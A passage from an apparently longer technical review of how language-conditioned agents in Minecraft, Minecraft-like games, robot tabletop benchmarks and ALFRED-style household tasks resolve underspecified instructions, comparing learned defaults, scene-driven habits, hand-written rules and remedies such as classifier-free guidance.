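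### Nebula: default or misunderstanding?

Chaturvedi and colleagues made Nebula by training Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. Nebula reads the whole conversation and all earlier moves, then writes its moves as lines of text such as "place orange 1 3 2", where the numbers identify a cell. On the original test it scored 0.39, about double the 0.20 of Neural Builder, which received only the latest two instructions, the moves between them and the current state of the zone.

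A higher F1 doesn't show what a builder has learned, so Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote a fairer test. It has 1,368 simple instructions for an empty zone, such as "Build a red tower in a corner", and a short program to check each kind of shape. A tower passes if its blocks are all in one column, starting at height 1 with no gaps. A tower "in a corner" can be in any of the four.

Nebula built all 504 towers with the right shape and height, and it used the right colour throughout the test. It was much worse at placement. Of the 746 correctly shaped structures whose instructions named a corner, an edge or the centre, only 38% were in the right place. The figure was 56% for towers, 30% for rows and 2% for diagonals.

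These misses are failures to follow the instruction rather than defaults, because "in a corner" leaves open which corner to use but still requires a corner. Nebula does seem to follow place words to some extent. Its towers were in the right place more than half the time, whereas a tower in a random cell would be right about one time in eight if the test mentions corners, edges and the centre equally often. To find out which corner Nebula uses most often, one would first have to exclude the towers that weren't in a corner.

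A default should give way when the instruction specifies something else, so one way to tell it from a misunderstanding is to name the detail and see whether the builder changes what it does. Another part of Chaturvedi and colleagues' test allows this check. The zone already contains one structure, and the instruction asks for another block. Nebula got it right 99.4% of the time when the block was supposed to touch the structure, but only 7.5% of the time when it was supposed not to. Most likely, Nebula puts new blocks against old ones almost regardless of the instruction, perhaps because the builders in the recordings usually did. After further training that included 109 examples of "touching" and "not touching", its accuracy on "not touching" rose to 97.8%.

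Nebula also has trouble with the phrase "a block". When told to place a block of some colour on top of the structure, it did so correctly in 74.2% of 178 cases. In most of the others, it put several blocks on top. When Chaturvedi and colleagues stopped counting the extra blocks as errors, its accuracy rose to 97.2%. They conclude that Nebula doesn't always interpret "a block" as a single block.

The training data may explain why a model told to place "a block" adds more than one. In one part of the corpus, human builders made 4.3 moves per turn on average, so a model trained on these games is likely to learn to make several. Adding extra blocks is still a failure to follow the instruction, since "a block" means one, but the cause could be a learned prior. Such priors can affect details that the command specifies as well as those it leaves open.

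Chaturvedi and colleagues trained Nebula further with squares, rectangles and diamonds added to the data, and the share of structures in the right place rose to 46% overall. For towers, it fell from 56% to 42%, although none of the added examples contained towers. The drop may be chance, since the comparison is between two trained models. If it isn't, where Nebula puts a tower depends partly on examples of other shapes.

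Colour would be a better detail to study. Nebula always used the colour it was given, so if it kept choosing blue when no colour was given, there would be little reason to suspect that it had misunderstood the instruction. But the published examples of building instructions all specify a colour.

### CraftAssist's hand-written rules

CraftAssist, the Facebook assistant, settles missing details in a completely different way. Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019), in *CraftAssist*, describe how the bot handles a command:

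1. A trained network, the parser, turns the typed words into a structured form. It sees only the text and knows nothing about the world around the bot.
2. An interpreter, which programmers wrote by hand, fills in the form using the bot's memory of nearby objects.
3. Scripts carry out the resulting task. To build something, they need a blueprint and an exact location.

For "build a tower", the form would contain a build action and the word "tower", but no location. The parser can leave such gaps, and Srinet and colleagues write that the interpreter has to deal with "under-specified programs like a BUILD with no arguments". The scripts can't start without a location, so if the player doesn't give one, a rule written by a programmer has to supply it.

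Gray and colleagues describe several of these rules. "Undo" reverses the last task unless the player names another. Words such as "tiny" and "huge" stand for fixed ranges of length, measured in blocks. If a player mentions "the barn left of the house", the bot looks for the closest barn on that side, as seen by the speaker. When the bot copies a stored house, it uses the size and colours chosen by whoever made the blueprint, which lists the material of every block. If it isn't clear which object the player wants destroyed, the bot can ask.

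Gray and colleagues don't list the default size, colour or location that the bot uses when a build command doesn't specify one, but they released the interpreter's code, so readers can look for the values there. Nobody can look up Nebula's defaults this way, because they are spread across billions of parameters.

One reason to write rules instead of training a network to do everything was that working out the moves in Minecraft is usually easy once the goal is clear, as *CraftAssist* notes. A companion paper, *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019), gives another reason, arguing that researchers should use the game's regularities to make learning easier rather than test whether a system can discover them.

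A hand-written default is a value that a programmer needed and typed in. It is neither a prior learned from players nor a preference of the bot's. Yet a bot with a rule to build in the north-east corner would do so more reliably than any cloned builder, and an observer who saw only the towers might mistake the rule for a very strong preference.

CraftAssist also makes it easy to separate defaults from misunderstandings. Suppose a player types "build a red tower" and the bot builds a grey one. If the form contains no colour, the parser missed the word "red". If the form contains "red", the error is in the interpreter or the scripts. If the player had not mentioned a colour, grey would be the bot's default. Nebula produces no such form between the command and the moves, so researchers have to infer what went wrong from its behaviour.

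### The missing tally

No one appears to have published a count of which colours, corners or sizes human or model block builders choose when they are free to choose. Mohanty and colleagues report what annotators asked about, and *BAP v2* reports how closely a model's blocks match a person's.

Gray and colleagues collected the data needed for such a count when they recorded every block that people placed in 2,586 Minecraft houses. The builders had 30 minutes, hundreds of materials and no guidance beyond the request for a house. *CraftAssist* doesn't report which materials they favoured. The houses would be especially useful because the builders weren't trying to guess what an architect had in mind, so their choices show their own defaults.

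Chaturvedi and colleagues' results imply that 126 of the 504 tower instructions given to Nebula named no place. Nebula built every one of those towers correctly, so their positions show where it builds by default. The published results don't give those positions, but Chaturvedi and colleagues have released both the model and the instructions, so running them again would reveal the positions.

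## When the scene, not the instruction, picks the goal

IGLU's empty building zone gives a builder few hints about what to make, but most game scenes give more. Abi Raad and colleagues describe a screen showing a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent could guess from the picture alone that it should cut the carrot, so its success wouldn't show that it had understood the instruction. The researchers therefore want test scenes that allow several actions, even when the test uses only one instruction.

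The averaging formula for cloned policies gives each goal a share that depends on the scene as well as the instruction, so the scene can determine the goal. If almost everyone who faces a knife and a carrot cuts the carrot, the instruction hardly changes the shares. A policy can then predict the players' actions from the scene without learning what the words mean. It will use the scene to settle details the command leaves open, but may also ignore details the command specifies.

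### SIMA without language

To find out how much of SIMA's success came from the scene, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version of the agent that received no instructions in training or testing. They then scored its behaviour against instructions it was never shown. The score of this no-language baseline shows how often habits that depend only on the screen happen to produce the requested result.

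Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes the behaviour of SIMA's no-language agent as "appropriate but aimless". Instructed to walk somewhere, it might gather resources instead, because players often do that. Across all the environments, it scored about a fifth of what the full agent did. On the No Man's Sky tasks where experienced players succeeded 60% of the time, the full agent succeeded 34% of the time and the no-language agent 11%. These figures are for the first SIMA, and SIMA 2 is much stronger.

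The 23-point difference shows that SIMA used its instructions. The 11% is harder to interpret because it is an average over tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and 11 of them involve mining. An agent that only mines would score 11%, and so would one that drifts between activities and completes each task about one time in nine, even though the first has a very strong default and the second has almost none. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the results for each task, or preferably a record of what the agent did when it failed.

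The no-language score also depends on how specific the instructions are. If the command is to mine carbon, an agent that ignores it and gathers another resource fails, but the same agent would pass if the command were "collect something useful". Vague commands therefore raise the no-language score, and success on them is weaker evidence that the agent understood anything.

Even a vague command narrows the goal more than no command does. "Build a tower" leaves the colour open but rules out mining. SIMA averages over what players did when the instruction was similar, whereas the no-language agent averages over everything they did in a scene. Some of those players were solvers following a setter's orders, so even the no-language agent's behaviour partly reflects what people ask for, not only what they do when left alone.

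*CrafterDojo* (2025) makes a similar comparison in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. Its agents start each task with the materials they need but little time, so they can't succeed just by playing normally until the right action comes up. Over 100 episodes per task, an instructed agent modelled on STEVE-1 consistently beat an uninstructed model. The gap was widest for placing a furnace and crafting stone tools, which the uninstructed model rarely did by chance.

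### Subtracting the habit

An agent can receive an instruction and still do what it would have done anyway, as STEVE-1 often did. Lifshitz and colleagues note that the model they built it on had the same problem. STEVE-1 and SIMA both use classifier-free guidance to counter it. At each step, the program computes the policy's action scores twice, with and without the instruction, and combines them:

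guided score = π(image, language) + λ(π(image, language) − π(image, ·))

Here π stands for the raw scores that the policy converts into probabilities, and the dot marks the missing instruction. The number λ sets the strength of the guidance, and λ = 0 switches it off.

In an invented example, an agent faces a tree, and a player tells it to go to a hut on its left. The agent can walk forward or turn left. The program computes each action's probability by raising e to the power of its score and dividing the result by the sum of the results for both actions.

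| Condition | Score for forward | Score for left | Probability of forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.4 | 0 | 80% |
| "Go to the hut", no guidance | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| "Go to the hut", λ = 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 35% |
| "Go to the hut", λ = 2 | −1.6 | 0 | 17% |

The instruction lowers the score for walking forward by 1, which isn't enough to overcome the agent's habit of approaching trees. With λ = 1, guidance applies the same reduction again, so the agent will probably turn left.

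STEVE-1 uses one network to produce scores both with and without a goal. Its developers removed the goal 10% of the time during training so that the network also learned to act without one. Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA with guidance switched off in some of their research environments. It did worse than with guidance but still better than the no-language agent, so guidance strengthens a response to language that the policy had already learned.

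The term the formula subtracts, π(image, ·), gives the agent's scores for each action in the current scene when it has no instruction, so it directly shows the agent's default at that moment. The program already computes these scores, so a researcher studying defaults could save them. But they cover only the next small action. To learn which tree the agent would chop or which corner it would build in, the researcher would have to let the agent act on this term alone for whole episodes and count the outcomes.

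When a command leaves details open, guidance also exaggerates defaults that come from the command's wording, but not those that come purely from the scene. Suppose a builder leans towards the nearest corner by the same margin with or without the command "build a tower". This lean is part of both sets of scores, so it cancels in the subtraction, and guidance leaves it at its original strength. But if the word "tower" multiplies the odds of choosing stone over wood by 1.5, guidance with λ = 1 squares that factor to 2.25. If a guided agent nearly always builds towers in stone, guidance may be part of the reason.

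### Scenes that give the task away

Researchers can study how scenes produce defaults more closely with robot arms, because they can set up the same table many times and change only the instruction. The policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models, which are pretrained vision and language models trained further to output actions. Like the first SIMA, they learn mostly by imitating recorded behaviour.

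Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to split such a policy into two parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here, v is the camera image and ℓ is the instruction. The vision-only prior, p(a | v), is how likely each action is in this scene when the instruction is unknown. The fraction measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once the action is known. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, knowing the action can't make that instruction any more likely, so the fraction is 1 and the policy equals the vision-only prior.

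The same argument limits what a policy can learn from language. An instruction can't provide more information about the action than there was uncertainty about the instruction itself. This limit is about 3.3 bits if ten instructions are equally common in a scene, and zero if only one ever occurs.

To see how far policies can get on the scene alone, Lian and colleagues trained some with the instructions hidden. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, a vision-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design with language. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, which has four suites of simulated tabletop tasks:

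| LIBERO suite | Success without language | Success with language |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always carried out the same task would score about 10%.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) observed roughly this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy trained with instructions, and checked which task it completed in each episode. On the Goal tasks, it carried out 97% of readable instructions, even when they replaced the episode's original instruction. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, it carried out a single default task, either turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. Its 10% to 13% success rate with these instructions came from episodes where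 the default happened to be the right task.

So an agent can obey almost every explicit command and still default rigidly to one goal when the instruction is empty. The training frequencies may not fully explain this default, because a policy that had learned to average over ten goals should spread its choices among them. Empty instructions were presumably unfamiliar to the policy, and the network may respond to them much as it responds to the wording of one task. SIMA's no-language baseline avoids this complication because it was trained without instructions from the start.

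On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT ignored its instructions. When Xie and Alanwar asked for a different object that was also in view, the policy still completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the requested one in at most 1%. A single policy trained on all the suites also followed instructions on Goal but not on Object. It had evidently learned to use language only in the scenes where it needed to.

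π0.5, another robot policy (π is part of its name), was less extreme. On the same Object episodes, it completed the requested task 28% of the time, the usual one 30% of the time, and neither in the remaining 42%. The training method therefore matters as well as the scenes.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether a predictive scene is enough to make a policy stop using language. They trained a policy on Goal with a coloured square painted into every image, using a different colour for each task. The policy didn't learn to read the task from the square. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the pretrained language ability already fitted the data, so learning the colours would not have improved the fit. SIMA 2 may have a similar advantage,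 since it starts from Gemini. However, a pretrained model can also recognise familiar objects and layouts from the start, and OpenVLA-OFT relied on those in the Object suite.

A policy may also encode its instruction without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from a policy's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, even though the policy's behaviour barely changed. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the usual task, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found strong internal reactions in π0.5 to empty instructions and to words for directions.

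Some apparent scene habits are habits of moving to particular locations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and closed its gripper on air. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates two possible causes by keeping a familiar scene and asking for a different object in it. Three policies went to the location used in the scene's original task. Others went to where the requested object had stood during training, even if something else was there now. The instruction does affect where these other policies move, but it directs them to a remembered location. Guidance would probably make this second kind of error worse, because the instruction causes it.

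### Asking for something unusual

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark in which every instruction goes against the habitual action. It keeps LIBERO's table layouts but assigns 50 new tasks, all possible but rare or absent in the training data. Some tasks ask for an object that had only been in the background, some for a longer sequence of actions, and some for objects the policies had never handled in training. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task or the old one instead.

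All three main policies mostly failed at the requested task. π0.5 touched the requested object 30.8% of the time and completed the requested task 13.2% of the time, but it completed the old task 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in only 0.4% of episodes and the old one in 78.6%. Their success at the old task shows that these policies were skilled enough to complete a task but did the wrong one.

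Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 grasped across 50 trials. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With no instruction, most were still there. With a new instruction, some moved to the requested object and others stayed at the usual one. The map for the empty instruction shows where the agent goes when the command favours no object. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for block builders.

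On one set of tasks, removing the usual object from the table raised the average rate at which robots touched the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their success rate from 20% to 40%. The instructions hadn't changed, so the usual object must have been drawing the robots away from what they had been told to do.

Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, applies the idea behind classifier-free guidance to the robot's movements:

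a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Here a_with is the movement the policy proposes with the instruction, and a_without is the movement it proposes without it. The formula is the same as SIMA's with ω = 1 + λ, except that it combines movements rather than scores. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. Higher values weakened the habit further but made the robot less accurate, because they exaggerate the size of the movement as well as its direction.

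In the simpler version, the policy itself proposes both movements, one with the instruction and one without. The better version uses a separate vision-only policy for the movement without instructions. For π0.5, this version raised success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. Guidance was much better at stopping the habitual action than at producing the requested one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

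STEVE-1's developers trained a single policy to act both with and without a goal. Doing the same with π0.5, by sometimes leaving out the instruction during training, cut its success on the new spatial tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%. One possible reason is that when a scene has only one task, leaving out the instruction teaches the policy to ignore instructions. Minecraft recordings contain many more activities, so a policy that ignores its goal will often predict the wrong action.

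A little extra data can weaken the habit considerably. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of each usual task and varied the number for each of four alternatives. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. Adding guidance raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30.

### Giving one scene several instructions

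*LangForce* addresses this by changing the training objective. The policy learns a vision-only prior alongside its usual language-conditioned behaviour, and training also rewards actions from which the instruction could be guessed. A movement that would suit any instruction gets no extra reward. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa. When a real robot had to pick the named vegetable from four on a table, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

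Lian and colleagues treat another SimplerEnv result as their key evidence that policies take shortcuts. A vision-only policy fitted its training data reasonably well but succeeded almost 0% of the time in the simulator. However, the ordinary policy, without their remedy, scored 55.2% there, so it must have relied heavily on its instructions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a scene-only strategy can fit the training data than that ordinary policies adopt one.

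They suggest that the more fundamental solution is to collect data in which one scene fits several tasks. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, found a way to do this with existing recordings:

1. Cut each recording at decision points, such as a moment when the robot turned right towards a hallway.
2. Show the image to a vision and language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and ask what else the robot could have done there. It might suggest going to a door on the left, along with a simple command such as "turn left".
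3. Give the simple command to a small policy that has learned only basic movements, and record the actions it produces.
4. Add the new instruction and actions to the training data as an alternative ending.

After this, the same image appears with different instructions and different actions, so the policy can't predict the action without using the words. The method raises the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, which had been too low for language to play much of a role.

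Glossop and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in three real environments. Its success rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained without the alternative endings, which tended to navigate sensibly but ignore the instruction. On a robot arm, the two policies did equally well with only one object on the table, but when there were also distracting objects, the policy trained with alternative endings succeeded about twice as often. This happened even though human judges rated only about 70% of the new labels as correct.

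*Lumine* (2025) takes a related approach with an agent for Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game. The agent first learned from 1,731 hours of play, almost all of it without instructions. At this stage, it readily interacted with nearby objects, characters and enemies, but it had trouble breaking what the developers call "behavioral inertia", for example when it needed to leave and travel to a particular place. The developers therefore took short clips from moments when players switched activities and had a language model write instructions for them. At those moments, the scene and the player's recent actions are a poor guide to what comes next, so the instruction carries more information.

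### From tabletops to open worlds

The robot results probably overstate how often game agents ignore explicit instructions. A player in a Minecraft forest might chop wood, hunt, dig, build or walk away, so a policy that ignores the instruction will often predict the wrong action. Among the robot tests, LIBERO's Goal suite is the closest match to this situation, and the policies followed instructions there. The results without language are also consistent with this explanation. On RoboCasa, the vision-only policy's success rate was 93% of that of the policy with language, whereas SIMA without language achieved about a fifth of the full agent's score.

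An open world has many moments with one obvious next step. A player who has opened a crafting menu will probably craft something, and one who is halfway through chopping down a tree will probably finish. Many of SIMA's short instructions, especially those that players wrote after free play, may describe what the screen already suggested. The scene could then strongly influence small choices, such as which tree to chop or whether to continue the current activity, even in an agent that uses language for larger ones.

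The findings apply more readily to vague commands. In LIBERO-CF, the scene has to override an instruction that names another object. When a player says "collect wood" and three trees are in view, the command doesn't specify a tree, so even a weak habit can determine which one the agent chooses. OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on Goal shows that following instructions reliably does not prevent this, since the policy followed nearly every readable instruction and still had one default task.

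Reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken the scene's influence. If each starting state in SIMA 2's practice tasks came with only one instruction, the agent could earn its reward by recognising the state and ignoring the words, as the robots did on the Object suite. If the developers used the same state with several instructions, the agent would need the words to know which task to do. It could still rely on the scene for any detail the checking program doesn't examine.

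## Task types and typical objects in household agents

The objects in a kitchen can reveal the task without the instruction, as objects on a tabletop can. An agent that sees an apple and a microwave might heat the apple regardless of what it was told to do. Shridhar and colleagues tried to prevent this when they chose ALFRED's tasks.

### How ALFRED's tasks came about

Each task starts as a short list of values: a type, a room, an object to pick up and usually a destination. There are seven types, shown here with goals that annotators wrote for them:

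| Type | Example goal |
|---|---|
| Pick & Place | "Put a watch on a table" |
| Pick Two & Place | "Put two pencils in a drawer" |
| Stack & Place | "Put a bowl with a spoon in it on the table" |
| Clean & Place | "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack" |
| Heat & Place | "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" |
| Cool & Place | "Put a slice of cold lettuce on a counter" |
| Examine in Light | "Read a book by lamp light" |

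A program picked the values for ALFRED's tasks and favoured whichever had been rare so far. If apples had come up more often than plungers, a plunger became more likely in the next task. Shridhar and colleagues did this to stop agents from ignoring the instruction and always carrying out a common task. The goal shares in the averaging formula, p(g | o, x), therefore partly reflect the sampling program, and an agent trained on ALFRED may learn that people want plungers moved far more often than they really do.

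Balancing the tasks can't remove every clue to what the agent should do. Shridhar and colleagues also tested single steps, by moving the agent through a demonstration up to that step and then letting it take over. In familiar rooms, an agent trained without language scored 87% on heating, and one trained with language scored 85%. An agent already standing at a microwave with a potato in its hand hardly needs the instruction. Language helped more with walking to the next object, where the agent without it scored 28% and the agent with it scored 49%.

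The planning program that produced the demonstrations knew where everything in the room was and generally took short routes. When either of two mugs would do, it presumably chose the one that made the plan shorter or easier to find. An agent trained to imitate these demonstrations sees only what is in front of it, so it has to imitate walks towards mugs it can't see. Which mug it picks when asked for "a mug" may therefore depend on the search algorithm and the random placement of objects rather than on how people use mugs.

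At least three online workers described each demonstration, and they left out different details. For a video of the agent rinsing a cloth and putting it back on a rack, one worker wrote the goal about the barred rack quoted above, and another wrote "Clean a red cloth". The second goal omits the destination, so an agent that received only this goal and left the clean cloth in the sink would presumably fail.

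Other workers then compared the three descriptions, and the researchers replaced any that a majority said described different actions from the others. This caught mistakes such as "egg" for "potato". It may also have removed some accurate but unusual descriptions, which would make the remaining language more conventional than ordinary speech.

### Filling in a form

With seven types and a few blanks to fill, an agent can treat a vague goal as a form. Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, built an agent that does this openly:

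1. A classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into categories, reads the goal and picks the likeliest of the seven types.
2. Four more classifiers read the goal and the chosen type. They pick the object, the destination, whether to slice the object, and a movable container such as a cup if the task needs one.
3. A hand-written template turns these answers into a list of steps. For Clean & Place, the agent picks up the object, puts it in the sink, turns the tap on and off, picks the object up again and puts it at the destination.
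4. The agent maps the room as it moves and works through the list.

Min and colleagues wrote the seven templates in under 20 minutes, after looking at just seven training episodes.

Suppose somebody tells FILM to "put a warm apple away". This command is invented, so the results below are what the design and the training data make likely:

| Open detail | What settles it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
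| Is the apple already warm? | Guess by the type classifier | No, so heat it first |
| What kind of object? | The command | An apple |
| Whole or sliced? | Guess by the slicing classifier | Whole |
| Where is "away"? | Guess by the destination classifier | A common destination for heated food |
| How to warm it? | Hand-written template | In the microwave |
| Where to look for an apple? | Guess by a learned search model | Near surfaces that often hold apples |
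| Which apple? | Fixed rule | The closest one on the map |
| When to stop? | Hand-written template | After putting the apple down |

The first guess, the task type, matters most because the later classifiers receive it as an input, so a mistake can affect their answers too. Given the ALFRED goal "Put a heated apple on the counter", the classifier would probably choose Heat & Place, since such goals ask the agent to do the heating. But the speaker may already have a warm apple and want it out of the way, which would be a Pick & Place task.

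The destination classifier must output a destination even though the command doesn't name one. Like STEVE-1's prior, it takes only text as input, so it predicts the same destination for a given command in every room. It also outputs only the most likely answer, so, like a greedy builder, it could send every apple to the most common destination.

FILM's search model divides the map into an 8-by-8 grid and uses the larger furniture seen so far to estimate how likely each square is to contain the object. FILM picks a square at random, weighted by these probabilities, heads there, and picks again every 25 steps until it finds the object. In unfamiliar rooms, the agent found its first object in 80.5% of episodes with the model, compared with 76.1% without it.

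FILM has no component that could store a preference for red apples, because its map labels every apple "apple" without recording its colour. But if the vision system recognises red apples from further away, it will add them to the map sooner and FILM will fetch them more often, which an observer might mistake for a preference. FILM also doesn't search inside closed cupboards, so it would appear to prefer mugs on the counter.

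The later agent in *Prompter* (2022) reuses FILM's language component and always turns an Examine in Light task into picking up the object and switching on a floor lamp. The label "floor lamp" presumably covers other lamps, since the lamp in one of ALFRED's examples stands on a night stand. A programmer chose this default, as with CraftAssist's rules.

### How much a goal alone can do

In an early test, Shridhar and colleagues gave a model only the goal, without step-by-step directions. It completed 0.1% of test tasks in familiar rooms and 0.2% in unfamiliar ones. A model given no language completed 0.2% in both, while one given only the directions completed 2.7% in familiar rooms and 0.5% in unfamiliar ones. The researchers concluded that underspecified goals were not enough to complete the tasks.

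The result is now mainly of historical interest. Two years later, FILM completed 24.5% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms from the goals alone, and adding the directions raised this to only 26.5%. The goals contained most of the necessary information, at least for an agent that knew the seven task types, but the early models couldn't carry out long tasks well enough to use it.

FILM still guessed some goals wrong, and language errors accounted for about a quarter of its failures in unfamiliar rooms. When Min and colleagues gave it perfect vision, it succeeded 55.1% of the time, and also giving it the correct task type and blanks raised this to 62.5%. The templates themselves mattered less, since a version that learned to write its own list of steps succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the original.

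### ALFRED's successors in 2026

*AtomTree* (2026) reports that the best methods complete fewer than half of the original benchmark's tasks. Agents do much better in ALFWorld, a simplified version that also comes in a text-only form. *ACCORD* (2026) reports 88.1% success on unfamiliar tasks, and *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) reports 94.0%. But ALFWorld's instructions follow a fairly fixed format, so these scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle vague instructions.

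EB-ALFRED is more useful here because it varies the wording. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it for *EmbodiedBench* from 300 ALFRED tasks, in six subsets of 50. The agent chooses from a list of high-level actions such as "find an apple", and the simulator handles the movements. In the common-sense subset, the instruction refers to objects indirectly, for example by calling a fridge "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days". The complex-instruction subset adds text around the request, some of it irrelevant. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) explains that both subsets derive from the same 50 short tasks, so differences from the base subset should mostly reflect wording.

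| Agent | Base | Common sense | Complex instruction | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 54% | 68% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 66% | 76% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 68% | 70% | 67.7% |
| RoboAgent | 72% | 48% | 64% | 67.0% |

The first three are general models with no special training for these tasks. All are now old, and the strongest models of 2026 probably handle indirect wording better. RoboAgent is a small model that Xu and colleagues trained on ALFRED. It nearly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, but it completed 12 fewer common-sense tasks than base tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the same number of each.

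One explanation is that RoboAgent learned ALFRED's usual phrases better than it learned what objects are for. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model write extra descriptions of each kind of object for the training data. But training on ALFRED doesn't always have this effect. WAP, a larger fine-tuned agent in their comparison, scored 66% on the base subset and 62% on the common-sense subset.

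Some indirect descriptions also fit more than one object. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to rinse "something for serving soup", and RoboAgent chooses a ladle. A bowl would also be reasonable, but an ALFRED task has one kind of target object, so an agent that rinsed a bowl would presumably fail. Choosing sensible defaults that differ from the ones the test expects can therefore lower an agent's common-sense score.

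These agents may rely little on images when choosing objects. Without images, GPT-4o averaged 58.0%, slightly above its score with them, and its common-sense score rose from 54% to 64%. The list of permitted actions names the objects, and the simulator reports in text whether each action worked. An agent that can choose a mug without seeing it is probably relying on names, the order of the list or general knowledge.

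Agents also sometimes conclude too early that a task is finished. Yang and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED and found that this accounted for 13% of the errors.

Agents can also carry knowledge over from earlier tasks. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent notes on how to reach intermediate goals, drawn from the agent's successes and failures, and its EB-ALFRED average rose from 54.7% to 68.3%. Notes like these could become another source of defaults. If the agent has a note that the microwave worked for heating food, it may use the microwave whenever a command doesn't specify how to heat something.

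### "Put a heated one in the sink"

Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, studied what happens when a command replaces an object's name with a pronoun or a loose description. They took ALFRED tasks from every type except Pick Two & Place, and kept only those that a small language model, LLaMA 3.1-8B, had been able to complete. They then made the references vague in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each instruction in a more conversational style and wrote an earlier conversation to go with it.
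2. The researchers made three versions of the conversation. One was unchanged. Another added a confusing name, such as a family member called Mrs. Rose when there was a rose in the room. The third had a confusing name too, and also lost some of its useful noun phrases.
3. They varied the references. In the explicit version, objects kept their names. In the mixed version, only the final command became vague. In the implicit version, the conversation became vague as well, apart from the first mention of the object.

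In one example, a speaker who has been talking about baking a potato asks the robot to put "a heated one" in the sink. The three conversations and three levels of vagueness combine to make nine conditions, with 2,700 items in all. The researchers tested planners on a sample of 1,000 tasks.

With the unchanged conversation, LLaMA 3.1-8B did much worse as the references became vaguer. It used SayCan, a method in which the model chooses each step from a list of possible actions.

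| References | Success | Wrong object | Right object, failed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| Mixed | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| Implicit | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% |

Identifying the right object became the main problem. GPT-4o-mini's errors of this kind rose from 7.1% with explicit references to 46.2% with implicit ones. Both models made fewer planning errors on the vaguest commands, probably because they had already chosen the wrong object in many attempts.

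Jiang and colleagues report that success fell by between 7.4 and 36.9 points. Both figures match LLaMA's results when compared with its 57.7% success on clear commands with no conversation. Adding the shortened conversation while keeping the references explicit lowered success by 7.4 points, so the smallest drop in the range comes from the conversation, not from vague references. Making the references implicit lowered success by another 29.5 points.

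For most of these commands, the conversation shows which object the speaker means, so they are strictly underspecified only when the conversation is missing. Without it, LLaMA still completed 13.1% of the mixed tasks and 9.4% of the implicit ones. Some descriptions, such as "writing instrument", identify the object on their own. In other cases, the object the planner chose by default may have matched the hidden target, as with SIMA's no-language baseline. A list of the objects it chose when it failed would show those defaults, but *REI-Bench* reports only error rates.

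The most effective remedy was to have the model rewrite the command clearly before planning. This raised LLaMA's success with the unchanged conversation by 12.1 points for explicit references, 3.5 for mixed and 7.2 for implicit. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to separating language understanding from planning. But the largest gain came where the references were already clear, and removing the conversation helped almost as much there, so part of the benefit must come from shortening the planner's input.

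Warning the model about vague references or asking it to reason step by step changed its success by about a point at most, and giving it worked examples made it slightly worse. Rewriting the command also made DeepSeekMath-7B, a model trained for mathematics, perform worse.

The results apply mainly to small models that might run on a robot. Larger models should be better at working out what "one" refers to, and even the small models often could when a person pointed out the problem. The planners also had to guess, whereas agents in DialFRED, another benchmark based on ALFRED, can ask questions.

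### Equivalent mugs

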